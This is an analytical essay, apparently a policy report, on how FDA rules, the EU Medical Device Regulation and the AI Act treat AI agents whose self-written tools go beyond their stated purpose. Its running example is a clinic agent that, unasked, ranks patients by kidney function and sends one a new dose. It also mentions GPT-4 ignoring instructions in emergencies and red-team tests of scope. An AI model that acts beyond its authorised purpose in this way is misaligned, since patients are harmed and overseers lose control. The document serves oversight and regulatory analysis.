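The seller is the most sensible choice for these duties, at least for scripts that its agent writes without a specific request from the clinic. The seller can compare what happens in hundreds of clinics and knows far better than any one clinic what the agent can do. The clinic should take on the duties when it knowingly adopts or alters a medical tool. Such a rule would give sellers a reason to restrict code-running tools before sale, but it would also make agents more expensive, and sellers would need access to logs that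 contain patients' data.

### Could the intended use include making tools?

The company could avoid the problem of unplanned tools by including toolmaking in the agent's stated purpose. For example, it could sell the agent as software that "writes and runs programs to help clinicians manage patients with diabetes". The kidney estimate, the ranking and the draft dose would then all fall within the intended use.

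The company would have to prove that the agent makes safe tools in general. It could collect several thousand realistic requests from clinics, have the agent write a tool for each, and ask doctors and programmers to check the results. It could then report how often the agent produced a dangerous tool and how often its safeguards caught one. This would be substantial evidence, and probably more informative than testing a single script.

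However, the results would apply only to requests like those in the test. A clinic might keep its records in an unusual format or ask for something nobody had thought to include. The agent would also accumulate tools, so after six months it could be combining scripts in ways the test never covered. If the company replaced the underlying model, it would have to repeat much of the work.

The broad purpose would also subject the whole product to the rules for its most dangerous use, in this case a dose change that could kill a patient. In the United States, the company would struggle to find a predicate. The FDA's criteria for treating a specific use as part of a general one would also weigh against the company, because changing a dose introduces risks that listing missed tests does not.

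A broad purpose works better when all the tools are harmless. The company could state that the agent writes scripts to count, sort and filter appointments and test dates. It would not need to predict each script, because a mistake in any of them would usually just waste some of a clinic's time, and the clinic could correct it. But that purpose would not cover the kidney estimate.

### Could a change plan list kinds of tools in advance?

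A PCCP might seem a better fit, because it is designed for changes after authorisation. The company could name the kinds of tools its agent may write and explain how it will check each tool before use.

The plan would first need to be attached to an authorised device. Suppose the FDA cleared the agent to estimate kidney function in adults with diabetes, for a doctor to review. The plan could then let the agent write scripts that apply the same published formula to records in new formats. Before a script ran on real patients' records, the system would test it on 500 stored cases with known answers and block it if any answer was wrong. The company would log every script and be able to restore the previous one.

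This could well work, because each case has a correct answer. The company would need to show that its 500 cases catch the mistakes an agent is likely to make. For example, these formulas use the level of creatinine in the blood, which laboratories report in one of two units, and a script that confused the units would produce wildly wrong estimates. The company would also have to explain to the FDA why scripts should differ between clinics and how doctors would learn about a change.

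The same plan could not cover the ranking so easily. Doctors may disagree about which of two patients is more urgent, so the company would need a panel of doctors to judge the rankings, and probably a study of patient outcomes. A ranking for a receptionist would also go beyond the cleared use, and the dose change and the message to the patient would do so even more clearly. A PCCP can't authorise a new intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes these plans as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses, or unrestricted model replacement".

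If the company described the tools more loosely, as "scripts that analyse blood results", the description could cover thousands of different tests and diseases. The FDA would then be approving changes that neither it nor the company could describe, whereas it recommends that a PCCP contain a limited number of specific changes. The agency might accept a somewhat wider category if every tool in it could pass the same kind of automatic test. In 2026 it began asking how PCCPs should work for generative AI.

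Even a narrow plan is safe only if the agent can't run anything outside it. If the agent wrote an unlisted script that ranked patients, the company could be selling a device that no longer complied with its authorisation. The company would therefore have to build the agent so that it could run only code that had passed the test for a listed kind of tool. The clinic could still ask for help with check-ups, and the agent could still estimate kidney function, but it would have to leave the ranking to a nurse.

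## How does the EU AI Act treat agents without a fixed purpose?

Device law applies to an agent only if someone has given it a medical purpose. The EU AI Act covers AI in every field, but much of it is modelled on EU product safety laws, and its strictest rules for AI systems also mostly depend on intended purpose. Those rules may therefore not apply to an agent that device law doesn't cover.

### The same idea outside medicine

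The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer. Three definitions in Article 3 matter most for agents:

- **Intended purpose** (Article 3(12)) is the use for which the provider intends the system, including its context and conditions. The provider specifies it in the instructions, the sales material and statements, and the technical documentation.
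- **Reasonably foreseeable misuse** (Article 3(13)) is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.
- **Substantial modification** (Article 3(23)) is a change after the system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alter the purpose the provider had assessed.

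Unlike the MDR's definition of intended purpose, the AI Act's definition mentions technical documentation. This should help regulators, but the Act requires the documentation only for high-risk systems, so the company that sells the appointment agent may have none.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, and build in automatic logging and human oversight. Their systems must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Under Article 6, a system can become high-risk in two ways:

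- **Annex I** lists EU product safety laws, including the MDR. A system is high-risk if it is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.
- **Annex III** lists uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and the administration of justice. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of these uses, with exceptions for some systems that pose no significant risk.

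Annex III includes triage of emergency patients, which is close to what the appointment agent does when it ranks people by their symptoms. An agent sold for ranking patients in an emergency department would be a high-risk system, but one that chooses who gets a cancelled slot at an ordinary clinic probably isn't, since the people on a clinic's waiting list are not supposed to need emergency care.

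Having a nurse approve each decision would not change this. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* reports the European Commission's view that human involvement does not alter a system's purpose and so does not affect its classification.

### Can a provider exclude high-risk uses in its terms?

A general-purpose agent has no single use to look up in the annexes. Its provider might hope to avoid both annexes by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms of service.

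The European Commission took a fairly strict view of agents without a fixed purpose in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission considers those uses part of the system's intended purpose, particularly when its capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks it may set a high bar for providers.

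Under the draft guidelines, an agent advertised for "any task in your organisation" may well count as a high-risk recruitment system, even if the company never mentions recruitment. This reverses the usual effect of leaving a use unmentioned, as under the MDR, where a product generally has no medical purpose if its maker never mentions a medical use.

The AI Act guidelines help less in medicine. Apart from a few uses listed in Annex III, medical AI becomes high-risk only through Annex I, and only if device law already covers it. The Medical Device Regulation has its own definition of intended purpose, which the guidelines cannot change. A general-purpose agent that could rank patients by kidney function therefore doesn't become a medical device just because its provider did not exclude that use.

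The test still depends on what the provider writes. The company that sells the appointment agent could put "for scheduling only, not for triage" in every document and would probably stay outside the high-risk rules, even if the agent could still access patients' symptoms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When the deployer changes the purpose

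Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. The third case explicitly includes general-purpose systems. For example, a hospital that buys a general office agent and uses it to rank patients arriving in the emergency department becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The hospital then has to manage the system's risks, document it and carry out the conformity assessment.

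The company that sold the agent then stops being the provider of that particular system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, still requires the company to give the hospital documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide access for testing. But the company owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

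A well-drafted exclusion can therefore protect the company both by helping to keep its agent out of the high-risk category and by leaving a hospital that ignores the exclusion to certify a product it may be unable to inspect. The hospital's patients would be safer if the company had to disclose how its agent fails. The company could fairly reply that it had warned the hospital, but the patients didn't choose to ignore the warning.

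### When the agent changes what it does

Article 25 is a poor fit for the clinic agent that began ranking diabetic patients by kidney function, because the article concerns people and organisations that change a system. Neither the clinic nor the seller chose the ranking, and the agent can't redefine its intended purpose because the Act leaves that to the provider.

The ranking might count as reasonably foreseeable misuse, since the Act's definition includes interaction with other systems as well as human behaviour. But the Act requires foreseeable misuse to be assessed only for high-risk systems, and this agent has not become high-risk.

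If the agent had been high-risk from the start, the ranking could be a substantial modification. The definition requires an unplanned change but does not specify who must make it. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events that help identify substantial modifications, which suggests that lawmakers expected some to arise while a system was running. A script that the agent saves and reuses could then require a new conformity assessment. The provider of a system that keeps learning can avoid this by describing the changes in its first assessment, much as an American manufacturer does in a predetermined change control plan.

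If the clinic knowingly adopted the ranking, a regulator could argue that the clinic had changed the agent's purpose. Under the Act, however, this change would make the clinic a provider only if the new purpose were high-risk.

Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any outside company whose tools or services the system uses, except for those offered to the public under free and open-source licences. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A provider can negotiate one with the maker of a calendar program, but not with a service that the agent finds and connects to by itself.

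CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, was preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility is divided between companies. The guidelines could settle whether an agent's own changes count as substantial modification.

### Rules for the model inside the agent

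Chapter V of the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which are roughly what engineers call foundation models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give information to companies that build on it, regardless of its intended use.

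Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps). The European Commission can also designate other models, and its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The rules for models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

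A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply. Under its safety and security chapter, as described in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), developers of models with systemic risk must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks that the model's capabilities could create. Their tests must include the model as part of an agent, using tools over a series of actions. Such tests could reveal capabilities beyond an agent's stated purpose that a test of appointment booking would miss.

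Sources differ on whether following the code creates a presumption of compliance with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues write that it does, but European Parliament Research says that only harmonised standards, the official technical standards for an EU law, can create one. The recitals to the 2026 amendments support the second view.

The rules for models are of limited use to the clinic. A badly ordered waiting list is not among the four dangers and is probably too small a harm to count as systemic. The developer's duties also don't pass to anyone else when the model gets a new purpose. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that a company can become the provider of a new model if it modifies an existing one using about a third of the original training compute, but connecting a model to a laboratory's ordering system requires no training.

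### Is a fixed purpose the Act's basic flaw?

Three analyses from 2026 agree that the Act is hard to apply to agents, but disagree about why. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) criticize intended purpose most harshly, calling the Act's reliance on a static purpose and on foreseeable misuse its "foundational flaw". They argue that a developer cannot foresee any of an agent's intermediate steps because the agent works them out as it goes. They also think the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down when a deployer takes an openly available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database.

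The second objection is weaker than the first. The deployer in Osmond and Jego's example has built a new AI system, so the Act would most likely treat it as the provider. Their argument about foresight is stronger but overstated. A developer can't predict every script, but it can foresee that an agent with patients' records and a code tool might rank patients. Osmond and Jego come close to accepting this when they criticise the British data protection regulator for worrying that an agent's purposes could be too wide. They reply that an agent is strictly bound by its instructions and the tools it can access. If so, a developer could make a narrow purpose meaningful by choosing the tools carefully, though the experiments on medical advice suggest that instructions alone limit an agent less than Osmond and Jego assume.

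Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act tacitly assumes that people can set meaningful bounds on a system when they deploy it, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided among clearly defined human roles. They illustrate the difficulty with these assumptions using a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes at a loss. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation.

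Current models would probably run the shop better. But the agent had the same purpose in both offices, and its success in one poorly predicted its performance in the other. An agent may therefore be hard to certify in advance even if it never leaves its stated purpose, and defining that purpose better would not solve the problem.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This fits the rules on logging and substantial modification, because a provider that can't reconstruct how its agent has changed can't show that the agent is still the system it assessed.

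Nannini and colleagues' conclusion does not rule out high-risk agents whose changes can be traced, such as an agent that runs only logged and approved scripts. They advise providers to start with an exhaustive list of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They also discuss using controls outside the model to limit the agent's access.

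Their paper also contains the best defence of the Act, which is that lawmakers deliberately defined AI systems by what they do so that the law would not need rewriting for each new design. The definition covers systems that work with varying autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and can influence physical or virtual environments, and agents fit this description. The European Commission agrees that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", though it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". But MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that the views of Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, prompted questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems.

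This is a good answer to the claim that agents fall outside the Act, but it doesn't show that intended purpose is the right way to decide which agents face strict rules. The appointment agent is almost certainly an AI system. Since August 2026, its provider has generally had to make sure patients know they are dealing with AI, but knowing this does little to help a patient whom the agent has moved down the waiting list.

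For one kind of harm, the EU's 2026 amendments regulate AI systems by their design and capabilities as well as their intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it by lacking adequate safeguards when the system's design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible.

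A similar test for medical work would make the appointment agent's seller responsible for triage that the seller could have foreseen and prevented, whatever purpose it had stated for the agent. This test would be harder to apply because ranking patients by urgency is useful when a qualified person asks for it and checks the result, whereas nobody needs an agent to make the banned images.

### Medical devices under both laws

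An agent that its manufacturer sells for a medical purpose may have to meet the requirements of both the MDR and the AI Act. According to MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance issued in June 2025 by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board, an AI medical device is high-risk under the Act if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it. The manufacturer's intended purpose determines the device's MDR class, which largely determines whether the device is high-risk under the Act. High-risk status under the Act does not raise a device's MDR class.

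Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* notes that only devices whose manufacturers can certify them without a notified body, such as certain Class I devices, may avoid high-risk status. If the company sold the clinic agent for ranking patients by kidney function, the agent would probably be in class IIa or higher, and so high-risk. A script that a clinic made for its own use under the MDR's exemption for health institutions would need no notified body, so it would seem not to be high-risk. The Commission's proposal to relax Rule 11 could also remove some software from the high-risk category, since software that dropped to Class I would usually no longer be high-risk.

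Industry groups wanted the EU to regulate AI in medical devices through device law alone. According to Taylor Wessing, the European Parliament proposed moving the Medical Device Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. In the final amendments, the EU moved machinery to Section B but kept medical devices in Section A. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, welcomed the change for machinery in *AI omnibus* (2026) but complained that medical technology had been "left behind".

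How the AI Act applies to medical devices is still unsettled. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where manufacturers need not meet AI Act duties because product laws such as the MDR already give equal protection. Its December 2025 proposal on device law would amend Annex I, so lawmakers may have to decide again where medical devices belong in that annex.

Medical device manufacturers did get more time. The Parliament and the Council approved the amendments in June 2026, and they took effect in July. The high-risk duties now start on these dates:

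| Route to high-risk status | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

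High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Union clarified that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider can keep selling new units of an old design. A company that launched a medical agent in July 2028 could sell it to private clinics for years under device law alone. If the agent had written itself 200 scripts in that time, someone would have to decide whether its design had changed significantly.

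## What would the FDA's 2026 ideas on generative and agentic devices change?

The FDA has begun to ask whether generative AI needs different treatment from older medical software. On 18 August 2026 it published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public, a follow-up to its 2024 briefing paper. In it, the FDA describes a way to judge risk, a way to test products that accept open-ended questions, and more checking after sale. It asks about agents separately.

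The ideas in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* are not policy. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency leaves open whether the law already allows what the paper describes. The FDA accepted comments until 19 October under docket FDA-2026-N-7874.

### Two scales for risk

The FDA would place each generative function on two scales. The first measures what the function does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels: giving information without pointing to an action, directing someone towards an action, acting under a health care professional's supervision, and acting alone. The second scale measures the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

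A score for someone's risk of a future cardiovascular event is at the informational end of the first scale, while a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs an action. Some software that acts ranks below the highest risk. For example, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than starting the orders for clot-dissolving treatment in a stroke, even with similar supervision. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy also ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department ranks high.

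The four things that the clinic agent did for its diabetic patients would probably fall as follows:

| Function | What it does | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List missed blood tests | Informs | Usually limited |
| Rank patients by kidney function for a receptionist | Directs action | Possibly severe, if a sick patient waits too long |
| Draft a lower dose for a doctor | Directs action | Possibly severe, but a doctor can catch the mistake |
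| Send the new dose to the patient | Directs action or acts alone | Possibly severe, and no professional checks it |

The message to the patient is the hardest to classify, because the agent acts when it sends the message, but the patient still decides whether to change the dose. Treating sending the message as autonomous action seems more sensible, because patients have little reason to doubt a message from their own clinic.

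*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two scales to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, since a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when nobody oversees it. This is a reasonable approximation, but supervision only gives someone a chance to catch errors. It doesn't make the software more accurate, and a doctor who signs 40 visit summaries an evening may not check each one.

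The FDA also suggests that the rating should depend on who the user is. The same output may be riskier when shown to a patient than to a professional, or to a generalist than to a specialist. The agency is particularly concerned about measurements, signal processing and laboratory-type tests, because the user often can't tell whether the result is right. A blood pressure estimate like Whoop's could do harm if it is wrong, even though it doesn't direct anyone to do anything.

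### When information becomes an instruction

The FDA uses the word "directiveness" for how strongly an output steers someone towards an action. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend", "should" and "consider".

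Suppose a man with diabetes asks an app what metformin does, types in his kidney result, and then asks what dose people usually take. The app answers, "Most people with a result like yours take 500 mg twice a day." He now has a dose for his own condition and may well take it, even though the answer isn't worded as a recommendation. Adding "talk to your doctor" might not make the answer less directive in the FDA's view, because it still gives the dose. This approach is better than the MHRA workshop's distinction between telling someone "you have" a disease and "you may have" it.

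The conversation also shows why the FDA is considering judging conversational products by realistic sequences of questions. Each of the man's questions is close to the one before, and a tester who tried only the first would have found a harmless explanation of a drug. Deciding which sequences are realistic is difficult. A manufacturer could draw them from logs of earlier use, but a new product has no logs, and its manufacturer has an incentive to assume that users will behave well.

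Too much caution can also do harm. The FDA wants to count unnecessary referrals to emergency care as well as missed emergencies, so a developer could not get a good safety score by having its product send everyone to hospital.

### Testing a device somewhat like a doctor

The FDA's main idea for testing comes from medical training. Examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and skills, since they can't test the doctor on every possible patient, and supervisors then watch the doctor work. The FDA is considering something similar for devices with too many possible inputs to test. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), which first reported on the paper, describes this as a "competency-based approach".

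The manufacturer would start with benchmarking, which means running the device through standard sets of cases without involving patients' care. Innolitics lists ten elements that the tests might cover, in four groups:

- **Safety:** recognising emergencies, staying within scope, and admitting uncertainty.
- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, and communication.
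- **Generalisability:** giving consistent answers to reworded or repeated questions, and working equally well for different groups of patients.
- **Agentic competence:** planning and acting safely over several steps, for agents only.

The FDA would choose the elements to fit the device's intended use and risk. The manufacturer would set the pass mark in advance and use judges independent of both itself and the model's developer. A language model could be a judge if it met the same standard of independence. The agency is wary of public benchmarks, partly because a model may have been trained on the answers.

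Clinical confirmation would come next. The manufacturer could run the device on past patients' data or alongside doctors who don't see its output. It could also use actors playing patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or run a prospective study, though only some devices would need a prospective study. For open-ended answers, the comparison might be with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician in practice. The law firm WSGR adds that the FDA may want manufacturers to test the clinician and the software as a team. It also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get, which might be a long wait or no care at all.

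The manufacturer would run all these tests on the finished device, including its instructions, filters and screen, rather than on the foundation model alone. A maker of lung cancer software could therefore get credit for removing the box for typed questions, because users could no longer ask the abscess question.

The element on scope is probably the most useful for a regulator that relies on intended use. Testers would try to push the device outside its purpose with hostile prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations that gradually change the subject. They would also penalize it for refusing questions it should answer. Manufacturers now mostly just state their product's purpose, but this test would require evidence that the product stays within it.

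The scope element can conflict with the emergency element. When Weissman and colleagues told GPT-4 not to give device-like advice, it still did so in every emergency they tried. GPT-4 would fail a strict test of scope, but a product that ignored a cardiac arrest to stay within its purpose would rightly fail the emergency test. Manufacturers would probably have to write a narrow exception into the intended use, such as telling people to call an ambulance. For the appointment agent, the exception would have to cover the receptionist's question about chest pain without allowing the agent to decide who can wait until Thursday.

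Lenz thinks the FDA's benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and isn't sure that new names will help. Lenz also notes that the FDA doesn't explain how a manufacturer should specify what a generative device is supposed to do, although the pass mark has to come from that specification. This second objection seems more serious, because a test can show that 97 per cent of answers were acceptable only if someone has decided what an acceptable answer is.

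The comparison with doctors is also imperfect. A doctor who passes an examination has had years of supervised training, so examiners can infer much that they did not test. A regulator can infer less from a model's score, because a model can do very well on difficult cases and still make an odd mistake on an easy one. The FDA's elements on reworded questions and different patient groups address some of this problem. The agency is proposing only to adapt medical assessment to device law, not to license software as states license doctors.

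### What the model's developer could tell the FDA

Manufacturers often know little about the foundation models they build on, so the FDA suggests a voluntary "master file" that the model's developer would send to the agency in confidence. It could describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its built-in limits, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a manufacturer could then refer to the file in its own application without seeing the contents.

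The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device is safe and effective for its intended use, so this part of the paper would not change who is responsible for what.

Master files could help the FDA check that devices stay within their intended use, because the foundation model influences what a device refuses to do. If the developer makes its model more willing to discuss drug doses, a device built on it might start answering questions outside its purpose, even though the device's manufacturer changed nothing. If the master file listed such changes, the FDA's reviewers would at least know to look for the problem. But disclosure would be voluntary, and the FDA recognises that developers have limited incentive to provide this information. A developer that earns little from medical products may not want to give a regulator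 details of its training data.

### Less proof before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative device before sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any change to the model, have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for declining performance as patients or data change.

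Innolitics has campaigned for this trade since 2024 and considers it the most important idea in the paper. The company argues that a premarket study tests one version of the software on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring continues through every later version and can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome because it sells regulatory and engineering services to these companies, but its argument about versions is sound.

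The argument understates patients' exposure to errors before monitoring detects them. Suppose the company got its agent authorised to rank patients, and the agent made 6,000 rankings each working day across 300 clinics. If one in 1,000 were dangerously wrong, there would be about 30 dangerous rankings a week. Doctors who reviewed a random 100 rankings each week would have roughly a one in ten chance of seeing a dangerous one that week. On average, the agent would make about 300 dangerous rankings before the doctors found one.

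Software could check every ranking, and the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Someone would then have to test the supervisor. A supervisor built on the same foundation model as the agent might also miss the agent's mistakes, because both could have the same gaps.

The trade therefore makes most sense when errors are visible and reversible. A badly worded explanation of a test result might qualify if patients can easily ask again, but a ranking that delays someone's care without anyone noticing is unlikely to. Lenz notes that the FDA has already offered a similar trade in its guidance on premarket approval and De Novo requests, but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

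Hall Render explains that changes to a generative product's foundation model, prompts, or information retrieval can be hard to specify fully in a predetermined change control plan. The model's developer may also initiate changes, and the FDA asks what contracts and technical controls would let a manufacturer notice and respond to them.

One possibility is to use the first benchmark results as a baseline. After a change, the manufacturer would repeat the tests and check whether the device still met the standard. Predicting each change would matter less, because the evidence would come from how the new version performed. This would work well for a monthly model update but badly for the clinic agent, which saves its own scripts. After a few weeks, 300 clinics could have 300 different versions, and there would no longer be a single finished device to test.

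### The questions about agents

The FDA asks how the standard a device has to meet should change with how much autonomy the agent has, which tools it uses, how people oversee it, and how its actions depend on each other. It does not propose separate rules for agents.

The last of these needs its own tests. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 99 per cent of the time will complete the whole sequence correctly only about 90 per cent of the time, if its mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them. A regulator who approved each step separately would therefore overestimate the agent's reliability.

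The benchmark for agents would test whether the agent keeps its plans within safe limits, detects when a tool returns an error, and stops for a person's approval before doing something irreversible. For the clinic agent, sending a new dose to a patient should require approval, because the clinic can't undo the message once the patient has read it. None of these tests deals directly with tools that the agent writes itself. A manufacturer could add toolmaking to the test cases, but that would test only the tools the agent wrote during testing.

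Many agents would never take the tests, because the FDA says that some uses, such as care coordination, clinical documentation, patient outreach and workflow support, may fall outside its authority over devices. The appointment agent's maker sells it for uses like these. The questions about agents apply when a function meets the definition of a device, for example because it controls another device or takes a clinically significant action.

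### How much would still depend on intended use?

Intended use would still decide whether a product falls under device regulation. The FDA restates in the paper that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", but it does not say which generative functions are devices or which it would choose not to regulate. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold issue that many developers need resolved. The FDA also does not say how the two scales relate to Classes I to III.

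Once a product is regulated as a device, its behaviour would matter more than it does now. The FDA would judge its risk by what its answers lead people to do, however the label describes them, and the manufacturer would have to show that the product stays within its purpose even when pushed to go beyond it. Intended use would still determine which competencies to test and what counts as out of scope.

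Lawyers disagree about how much this might affect products that currently fall outside device regulation. Crowell & Moring thinks the FDA is moving towards judging products by substance and context, and advises companies that have treated their tools as unregulated to look again. WSGR accepts that the grid doesn't determine whether a product is a device, but suspects it reflects how the agency is thinking about classification and enforcement discretion. Both may be right about the FDA's attitude, but Congress made intent part of the definition of a device, and a discussion paper can't change that definition.

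The appointment agent's ranking of patients by symptoms would probably score as action-directing with severe consequences, which is the sort of function the FDA wants to examine closely. But nobody would score it, because the agent's maker sells scheduling software and has no reason to apply.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments offering varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, supported the idea of the two scales but wanted them kept separate from legal classification. It asked the FDA to determine first whether each function is a device at all, including under the exclusions Congress wrote in 2016. It also worried that different reviewers would place the same product differently on the scales, and asked for objective criteria with worked examples.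 That request is fair, because even a message about a metformin dose is hard to place.

The Chamber also objected to abrupt category lines, because companies might design products around the lines instead of around the risk. Some of this is unavoidable, since a product either needs a 510(k) or it doesn't, and companies already describe their products in ways that avoid the cost of one. With a scale based on behaviour, they would at least gain less from the wording.

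The Chamber argued that a product is not riskier merely because a patient uses it. It contrasted a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine now. The distinction is sensible, but it works only if the first tool still only collects information when the patient asks what to do before the appointment.

The Chamber's other main objection was to the word "competency", which it thought implied that software has general, human-like ability. It wanted tests to cover specific tasks within the intended use and to identify where a product is unreliable. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because the FDA would also choose its tests to suit the intended use. The difference matters most for products that accept almost any question, because their makers can't list all the tasks.

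Groups representing doctors and hospitals were more concerned about who would be responsible for the devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want technology companies to answer for safety and performance because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument is mostly right for the model and its built-in limits, which a small practice can't inspect. It is less convincing for decisions that only the clinic makes, such as connecting an agent to the laboratory's ordering system. The AMA, the largest American doctors' association, called for oversight that varies with risk and supports responsible innovation.

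In 2025 the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in real use and received more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, while device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules and opposed universal new requirements. If both sides still hold these views, the proposed trade of less evidence before sale for more monitoring afterward will be hard to negotiate. Companies would welcome the reduced evidence requirements, but patients would have good reason to refuse unless the monitoring were compulsory.

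It is uncertain whether the FDA could require monitoring after sale. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit within existing processes, but that those for monitoring may need new legal authority. If the FDA relaxed its demands before sale and then found that it could not enforce the monitoring, patients would face the added uncertainty without the protection that was supposed to justify it.

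### What happens next

According to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026), the FDA plans to develop a policy on generative AI in medical devices. The policy may not arrive in fiscal 2027, which ends that September. Covington says formal policy could take several months or years, citing the FDA's earlier policy work on AI devices in general. The agency published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

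The FDA authorised the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had provided for them or the agency had issued guidance on them, so companies did not have to wait for the guidance. The agency could do the same with agents by clearing a product with a narrow purpose and publishing the tests it had to pass. Later manufacturers would have a predicate to copy, but only for agents whose makers had chosen to call them medical.

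## What else could set the limits of an agent?

Under medical device law and much of the EU AI Act, regulators start from what a company says its agent is for. They could instead start from what the agent has permission to access, what its model can do, whether anyone has licensed it to practise, which company built it, or what it has done, according to its logs.

The clinic agent is a good test of these alternatives. It went from listing missed blood tests to ranking diabetic patients by kidney function and sending one of them a new dose.

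### A list of permissions

A regulator could authorise an agent together with a list of the tools and data it may use and the actions it may take. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, a program outside the model would check the request against the list and allow it, block it, or hold it until a person approves. This check would work even if the model doesn't follow an instruction to stay within the list.

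A list for the clinic agent might look like this:

- **Calendar:** read and change appointments.
- **Records:** read the dates of all patients' tests, but read notes only for the visit the agent is summarising.
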